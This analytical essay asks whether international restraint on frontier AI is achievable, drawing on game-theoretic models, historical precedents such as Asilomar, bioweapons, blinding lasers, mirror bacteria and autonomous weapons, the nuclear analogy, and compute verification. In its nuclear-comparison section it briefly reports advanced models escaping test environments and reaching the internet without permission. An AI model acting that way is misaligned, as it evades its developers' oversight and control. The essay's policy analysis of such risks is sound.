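Repetition can make restraint rational in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each side halts until the other cheats, then races in every later round. Keeping the agreement earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if *d* is one half or more.

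Kluth credits repeated play with the stability of the Cold War but doubts that AI offers anything so stable. The model supports his doubt if one side could win decisively in a single round, because the other side may then have no later round in which to punish it. Competition between successive chatbots is repeated play, with a new round every few months, but a single round might decide the race to a superintelligence. If so, an agreement based on repetition would have to come well before anyone thought the last round was near.

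Verification can help even in a single round. Suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of discovering cheating in time, after which both sides race and get 1. Cheating against an honest rival is now worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, less than the 3 from halting. A side that halts now expects 0.75 instead of 0 if the other cheats. That is still slightly less than the 1 it would get by racing from the start, so with these payoffs, each side should halt only if it sees at least a 20% chance that the other will too.

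This is now a *stag hunt*, the game Kluth hopes the United States and China can play. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Neither gains by leaving if the other stays.

Repetition is less reliable in the game of chicken, where a side may refuse to give way now so that its rival expects the same next time. In a more elaborate race model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which Hatz reviews, investing in safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Competition is also particularly dangerous in their model when the competitors are closely matched. Near equality may therefore be the best time to negotiate, but also the time when failing to agree is most dangerous.

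### When an actor would accept a halt

These considerations fit into one inequality. An actor, whether a government or a company, accepts a halt if

*r* × *L* > *G* + *c* × *O*

Here *r* is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the actor expects from the halt, and *L* is its loss in a catastrophe. On the other side, *G* is the gain it gives up by halting, *c* is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, and *O* is the actor's loss if it is overtaken as a result. The decision depends on the actor's own beliefs, so a real danger that it doesn't believe in has no effect.

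The table applies the inequality to three imaginary technologies at three dates, using invented numbers with *L* fixed at 1,000 and *O* at 200. The actor accepts when the balance, which is the left side minus the right side, is positive.

| Technology | Date | *r* | *r* × *L* | *G* | *c* | *c* × *O* | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its makers foresee the danger | Early | 6% | 60 | 10 | 10% | 20 | +30 |
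| | Middle | 6% | 60 | 40 | 15% | 30 | −10 |
| | Late | 4% | 40 | 90 | 30% | 60 | −110 |
| The danger becomes clear slowly, and inspection improves | Early | 1% | 10 | 20 | 40% | 80 | −90 |
| | Middle | 5% | 50 | 40 | 25% | 50 | −40 |
| | Late | 12% | 120 | 60 | 5% | 10 | +50 |
| The danger becomes clear, then use spreads quickly | Early | 1% | 10 | 10 | 20% | 40 | −40 |
| | Middle | 8% | 80 | 30 | 10% | 20 | +30 |
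| | Late | 8% | 80 | 90 | 20% | 40 | −50 |

When the makers of a technology foresee its danger, the best time to agree on restraint is early. They learn nothing by waiting, profits grow, and eventually there are copies that a halt would not reach. With a second kind of technology, nobody has a good enough reason to stop until the danger is plain and inspectors can catch most cheats. With a third kind, agreement becomes possible for a limited time, then stops being possible.

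Every party whose consent is needed must accept an agreement at the same time, so it is not enough that one of them benefits on balance. The Soviets refused to freeze missile numbers in 1964, when they were behind, and Nixon refused a freeze in 1969, when the Americans had a new missile to protect. Each side might have accepted a freeze at a time that did not suit the other.

Some arguments against an AI agreement rest mainly on the cheating term. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the United States would largely obey any treaty limiting AI, while Chinese officials would make sure that China did not. Suppose an American official who shares this view puts *c* at 90%. With *O* at 200 and *G* at 30, he would accept the halt only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 21 percentage points.

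The institute adds that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else. That is plausible if China expects to cheat successfully. But a country that expects both sides to comply may refuse a freeze because it is behind, as the Soviets did. Better inspection would reduce *c* whatever the Chinese government intends, so the argument supports insisting on verification more than ruling out an agreement.

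Negotiators can change the other terms too. The Quincy Institute, which favours a less military American foreign policy, notes that the main Cold War arms agreements were usually narrow but had strong verification. A narrow agreement also requires each side to give up less, but as Gerard Smith warned in 1969, it can divert the race into whatever it leaves out. Negotiators can also make refusal less attractive. O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies for countries that did not join.

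### The effect of numbers

If each actor independently has an 80% chance of accepting a halt, the chance that three actors all accept is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten actors, it falls to about 11%, and each would need about a 93% chance of accepting for the chance of unanimous agreement to reach 50%.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) makes the same point about nuclear disarmament. It asks readers to picture the leaders of all nine nuclear states negotiating, and calls the number of leaders and issues to align apparently "overwhelming" compared with the two sides of the Cold War.

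But real governments do not decide independently. The chance that ten accept may be almost as high as the chance that one does if the others all follow the most powerful state, or close to zero if each waits for the rest. Some agreements also do not need everyone to join. China and other nuclear powers usually stayed out of the US–Soviet limits, as the Quincy Institute notes, but their forces were too small to undermine those limits. The relevant number is how many actors could ruin an agreement by refusing. For frontier AI, that number is already above two and may rise as methods spread.

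### Two late agreements

People who believe nuclear agreement was easier earlier usually point to the American monopoly, when only one country had bombs to give up. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* presents the 1946 proposal as a parallel to a pause in AI. But it also says the Soviets refused because they feared losing the chance to get the bomb, and that fear was strongest while the Americans were ahead.

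Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research institute RAND take the opposite view in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025). According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not regard such proposals as fair. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

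The partial test ban of 1963 also came late, after the harm was visible. Fallout from the American test of 1 March 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

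The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. American designers used underground explosions to develop the small warheads for multiple-warhead missiles. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Above all, both superpowers already had the hydrogen bomb, which Vannevar Bush's 1952 proposal might have kept them from perfecting.

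The non-proliferation treaty achieved more. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Only two of them, China and Israel, are generally believed to have had it by then. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, and serious negotiations began in 1965. Under the treaty, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it, and those that had it promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

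This is good evidence for Boudreaux and colleagues' account of why the superpowers sponsored the treaty. But the superpowers were asking other countries to give up weapons that most of them had never built. For Japan and West Germany, the treaty imposed restraint before they had tested any weapon. It was least successful where it came late. As Bunk's reprint of the Asterisk essay notes, the countries that stayed out at first included France and China, which already had bombs, and several with active weapons programmes, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

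The treaty supports both views. The superpowers sponsored it only after they had become vulnerable to each other, and the countries that gave up least found it easiest to join. The treaty does not account for all of the restraint, since governments that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse to join, and some of them had American protection.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent the superpowers from building more warheads or other countries from developing their own. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 9,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them and joining. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), at the Livermore weapons laboratory,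 reported rapidly rising concern that the bargain behind the treaty was about to collapse.

Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will find a similar basis for an AI agreement until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed one, which Hatz also reviews. Each state would be able to sabotage the infrastructure that others need for superintelligence, and this threat would deter them from seeking dominance through it. Enough mutual vulnerability may already exist. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that the superpowers will still be vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons after artificial general intelligence arrives. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still retaliate, which lowers *O* and makes a halt easier to accept today.

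Waiting for both sides to become vulnerable was dangerous even with nuclear weapons, as the Cuban missile crisis showed. Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten its makers as well as their rivals, whether or not the two sides were equally strong. Governments could therefore agree to limits before their AI systems were equally capable, but they would have to believe in the danger before seeing it.

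## What happened when other technologies were restrained early?

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments because of a danger that nobody had seen. Biologists stopped the work, and people who want restraint in AI often cite the pause as a precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on how far the technology had developed, who had to agree, how anyone could check, what the parties gave up and whether they kept their word. Biological weapons, blinding lasers, mirror-image bacteria and autonomous weapons turned out quite differently on all of these points.

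### Recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called to ask him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he put off the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a fairly easy way to move foreign genes into bacteria, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

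Berg and ten colleagues published their appeal as a letter in *Science* the following summer. They asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment, though most other work could continue. One kind would have given bacteria an antibiotic resistance or a toxin-making ability that they did not have in nature. The other would have joined genes from tumour or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

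As far as anyone knows, the moratorium held, although nobody had the legal power to enforce it and nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, its members knew one another, and nearly all of them depended on public grants. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results, and publication was the main reason to do the experiments.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the risk. The safest experiments needed ordinary hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms with filtered air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter less. A few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes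 of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored them. It relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as experiments suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, later decided that the alarm had been needless. He may have been right about the biology, but the pause delayed a few laboratories by some months, and human insulin made by modified bacteria still reached patients in 1982. That delay seems reasonable given what Berg knew in 1974. It helped that the scientists planned to use the time to design precautions, and that they could safely test many of their fears afterwards.

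Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he noted that most of the scientists at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and their government had already begun a secret programme to apply the same genetic techniques to weapons.

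### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, long after the United States had developed them. American scientists had worked on them since the Second World War, and the army kept stocks of several germs and toxins. Nixon, who needed nobody else's consent, limited American work to defensive research and ordered the army to destroy its stocks, which it had done by 1973.

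Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. Germs act slowly, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A cheap way to kill huge numbers of people would mostly have helped countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, so the United States stood to gain if nobody had one.

Nixon's decision helped diplomats agree on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Inspection seemed nearly hopeless at the time, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons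 plants.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. From 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officials presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

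The lack of inspection also hurt the members that obeyed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no weapons programme. If inspectors had gone to both countries in the 1970s, the Soviets would have found it harder to hide their work and perhaps had less reason to do it.

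Even so, the United States was probably right to sign. The Soviets had a very good chance of cheating undetected, but American nuclear weapons limited how much the United States could lose if they did. A government could not rely on such a limit if the banned technology itself determined which country was stronger.

More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. From 1995 to 2001 the members worked on an inspection system, which the United States rejected, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose drug companies' secrets. The convention has made the weapons disreputable, but nobody can be very confident that every member obeys it.

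### Blinding lasers

A strong enough laser can burn the retina of someone far away, and surgeons cannot repair the damage. By the early 1990s several armies had prototype weapons that could do this. The US Army was preparing to buy one, and a Chinese company was advertising another for export. Sweden had begun asking for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought experts together to study the injuries. The Pentagon resisted a ban for years but changed its policy in September 1995, partly because of the argument that American soldiers would be among the victims if the weapons spread.

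The ban followed in October as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add rules on particular weapons one at a time. They decide by consensus, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) cites the laser ban as a rare case in which they reached it.

The protocol is narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not research or production. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even though some of these can damage eyes. Like the ban on biological weapons, the protocol has no inspectors.

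There is no good evidence that any army has used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban. The US Army cancelled its purchase in the same month, so the campaign probably stopped at least one weapon just before it entered service. Few soldiers may have needed such a weapon, though, since anyone who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him as well.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have already made mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but nobody can yet build a whole cell.

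In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might hardly respond to a mirror infection. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them. If mirror bacteria could live on simple nutrients that have no mirror-image form, they might spread without any natural check. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade. They asked laboratories not to attempt it and funders not to support it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the work.

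Other scientists took up the call in 2025 at meetings including one for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None of this binds a government, and the only real check is funders' ability to refuse applications. A determined laboratory with its own money could ignore the funders, though for now it would probably fail.

Scientists lose little by holding back here because chemists can still make small mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs since the body breaks them down slowly. The disagreement is over where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make longer mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. If they wait longer to set a limit, some of them will have to give up more work.

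Of the five restraints, this one came earliest in the technology's development. Its success so far is little evidence that restraint works, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the last two years anyway. The case for it is also theoretical, since, as with superintelligence, nobody can safely test the worst fears by building the technology. But the scientists described a specific mechanism, and people who had wanted to build mirror cells found it convincing.

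### Autonomous weapons

Armies want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. If a pilot has to pick a drone's targets over a radio link, an enemy can jam the radio, but an autonomous drone can finish the attack without the link.

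Some autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a separate order for each shot, and Israel has long made a drone that hunts for radars and crashes into them. So when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, it was too late to ban them before they were used. The main campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

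Observers disagree about whether anyone already uses the kind of autonomous weapon that campaigners most want to prohibit. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". But Swissinfo reported that neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm at a press conference that anyone had ever used one. WGCU writes that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the radar-hunting drone fits the ICRC's, and partly a result of secrecy, because armies rarely publish how large a role people played in a particular attack.

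Militaries seem to be moving toward autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, as telling the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy." Israel and the United States have used AI to help choose targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting. A system that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, but an officer who has to approve hundreds of suggestions a day may not have much control.

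The December 2021 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended without agreement on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Austria, New Zealand and others wanted a total ban, while Russia and the United States offered a voluntary code of conduct. Two years later, the members told an expert group to work out the elements of a possible instrument by 2026, again by consensus. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate did not require the result to be a legal instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had just asked governments to conclude a legal instrument by 2026.

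Supporters of a treaty then tried to build pressure elsewhere, including at the Vienna conference of April 2024, where Schallenberg spoke of an Oppenheimer moment. More than a thousand people attended, and the conference ended with a chair's summary that favoured a legal instrument. No government had to vote on the summary or commit to anything.

Governments did have to vote at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. The figures below are for its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

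| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* notes that the United States had supported the first two resolutions before it changed sides. The October 2026 text was also firmer than the 2025 one. It called on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations", whereas in 2025 the Assembly had asked them only to finish the groundwork with a view to negotiating later.

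Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough, and it has often used procedure to slow the talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted outside observers, so delegates had to meet informally. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, and before the 2026 conference it proposed taking five years to draft them.

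China is probably less supportive of a ban than it sounds. Fortune (2021) listed it among the countries that wanted one, but China has defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off after launch. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on it while giving up almost nothing. India voted against the 2023 resolution because it considers a binding treaty premature and wants these talks to stay in the CCW. It was not among the opponents in later years.

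### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. The report included a definition of the weapons and elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether the agreement would be binding. By then, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. In October seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years instead.

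The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes what happened to the text next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, the operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters gave up the promise of a protocol and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed governments to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the commitment to negotiate and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions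 and restrictions were gone.

The members therefore have two years to work something out, and an expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Its view seems closer to the truth, because any binding protocol in 2028 will again need the consent of Russia and the United States.

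Russia was more obstructive than the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians had acted in bad faith, Antena 3 reports. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* counted about 100 countries in favour of binding rules, but sources disagree about where France and Germany stood. WGCU puts both among the states that wanted a strict timetable for such rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

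Campaigners blame the consensus rule, which allows any one of 128 governments to block a decision. The rule matters, but under it the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. The Pentagon dropped its objections to the laser ban, which covered a weapon it could do without. But in 2026 Russia was fighting a war in which drones were central, and the United States was developing autonomous weapons.

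Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the countries that object, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty can influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks, according to WGCU. But the ban has weakened since war returned to Europe. ThePrint mentions recent withdrawals by European countries that feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because its members would be giving up a weapon whose military value is still rising.

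Checking compliance would be difficult too. It is even harder to tell from outside whether a drone's software waits for a human decision than to count the warheads on a missile in its silo. An army could show inspectors a version that waits and install another in wartime. Rules about how armies use the weapons might be easier to check than rules about their design, but investigators would usually be looking into attacks that had already happened.

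Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said afterwards that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Since the Vienna conference, the technology has gone from prototypes to the verge of wide use, while diplomats have produced only a definition.

### What the successes have in common

| Case | Stage when people sought restraint | Who had to agree | Checks | Cost to the parties | Did it hold? |
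|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Just after the method worked | A small field of scientists, then their funders | Peers, journals, later grants | Some months' delay | Yes, until guidelines replaced it |
| Biological weapons | After stockpiling | One president, then treaty members | None | Low for the United States | The Soviet Union cheated for 17 years |
| Blinding lasers | Prototypes and first sales | CCW members, by consensus | None | Low | Apparently yes |
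| Mirror-image bacteria | Before a prototype | Scientists and funders | Funders' decisions | Low so far | Too early to tell |
| Autonomous weapons | After the first simple versions | CCW members, by consensus | None agreed | High and rising | No binding limit exists |

Five famous cases are not a fair sample, because writers who favour restraint tend to cite Asilomar and sceptics tend to cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a broader survey of technological restraint and its lessons for AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because a technology that nobody built leaves little to notice. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that people will build whatever they can.

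These cases are weaker evidence that governments and companies stop when something is dangerous. They abandon many projects because they cost too much or work badly, which can look like prudence. Even in the five cases here, it is hard to know what would have happened without restraint. A list of examples, however long, does not give the odds that the next attempt will succeed.

How much people had to give up is a better predictor of whether restraint succeeded than how early they acted. The biologists lost a few months, and the armies that gave up blinding lasers kept every other kind of laser. Nixon acted late, after the United States had built up stocks, and the country kept its promise. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, before AI made most of them practical, and have agreed on no limits. Acting early helps mainly when it leaves people with less to give up, as it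 may with mirror bacteria.

The successful limits were also easy to describe. Scientists knew which experiments to put off, and a manufacturer knows whether it has designed a laser to blind people. Nobody has yet defined an equally clear limit on autonomy. None of the successful limits included formal inspection, which suggests that parties can do without it when they would gain little by cheating. The Soviet programme shows the danger of assuming that a rival also sees little to gain.

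In the clearest successes, the people who gave something up were also among those in danger. Laboratory workers would have been the first to catch an escaped germ, and American soldiers could have been blinded by another country's laser weapons. The leading military powers seem to expect autonomous weapons to hurt mostly others. The makers of a superintelligence would be among its victims if they lost control of it, but they would have to give up far more to halt their work than the biologists did in 1974.

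## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold for AI?

Leaders of AI companies often invite comparison with the people who built the bomb. In a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, cited here from Minval Politika's translation, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who study nuclear policy, report that Dario Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has likened himself to Leo Szilard. When people ask Sam Altman how to regulate AI, he often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent agency for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

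AI and nuclear weapons are both powerful, but whether people can restrain AI as they have partly restrained nuclear weapons also depends on six more specific features. AI looks harder to restrain on most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies | AI, within one country |
| Peaceful uses | Power and medicine, with fuel that differs measurably from bomb material | Nearly every industry, often with the same model | Nuclear weapons |
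| Visible danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Warnings, and incidents with limited damage | Nuclear weapons |
| Threshold | A test explosion | Nothing as clear, so laws use the amount of computation in training | Nuclear weapons |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy it | Nuclear weapons |
| Controllable material | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Nuclear weapons, by a smaller margin |

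### Where the two differ

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. But private ownership also makes restraint easier in one way, because a government can pass a law that stops its own companies, whereas nobody could order Truman or Stalin to stop. LaRoche and Panda also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. It is probably more urgent, but it is less clear that it is harder, since a government has legal power over its own companies and none over a rival state.

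Gibbons is mostly critical of nuclear analogies but finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide alone whether to release a model that other people could use to harm millions. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A similar rule for AI would require companies to get outside approval before releasing a model.

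Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors can measure the difference between the products. Power-station fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while bomb material contains about 90%. In AI, the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a customer-service chatbot, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear framework largely because AI is a general-purpose technology. This also makes a broad halt disruptive. Switching off every AI chip in a country would affect its hospitals and banks, which giving up the hydrogen bomb would not have done. A workable limit therefore has to distinguish training new frontier models from running existing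 ones.

No AI incident has yet won public support for international control as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Panda and LaRoche doubt that these incidents will create lasting political pressure, because they caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. They add that the world cannot wait for something worse. A disaster might not help much anyway. Hiroshima also set off Stalin's crash programme to build the bomb, and after a comparable AI disaster some governments might decide that they needed the technology that had caused it.

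Nuclear weapons also had an obvious stopping point in the test explosion, which designers needed and rivals could detect. No single event marks the arrival of a dangerous AI model, so lawmakers have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main examples. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶.

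These thresholds go out of date. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, well below California's threshold. GPT-5 may already be below it, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

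The comparison fails most clearly on copying, because a trained model is a file, while every new bomb needs its own material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt models, while bomb material can be tracked. Controls on production can therefore prevent new models, but they do little about stolen or published copies of existing ones.

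### Chips and uranium

The strongest parallel is between the materials. Bomb-makers need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are slow and expensive to produce, and frontier AI developers need huge numbers of advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that very few firms can make those chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory capable of making frontier chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Haydn Belfield has proposed a version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips, in which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful ones.

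Chips are still harder to control than uranium in some ways. Hatz reports Sastry and colleagues' warning that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. About 20 million frontier AI chips also already exist, and better algorithms get more out of each one. But AI chips fail or become obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. If factories stopped making AI chips, the world's supply of computing power would gradually shrink.

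Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing a limit on compute into three tasks:

1. **Track new chips.** Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If they cannot track a factory's output, it has to stop production.
2. **Find existing chips.** Owners declare what they have. Inspectors check the declarations against sales records, satellite images, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers.
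3. **Check what registered chips are doing.** Inspectors make sure that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

For the third task, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, some inside the chips, some outside them and some that rely on people. One method is to repeat part of the declared work. In a simple version, a developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data it used. Inspectors choose one interval, repeat that part of the training on chips they trust, and compare their result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer probably did the work it declared.

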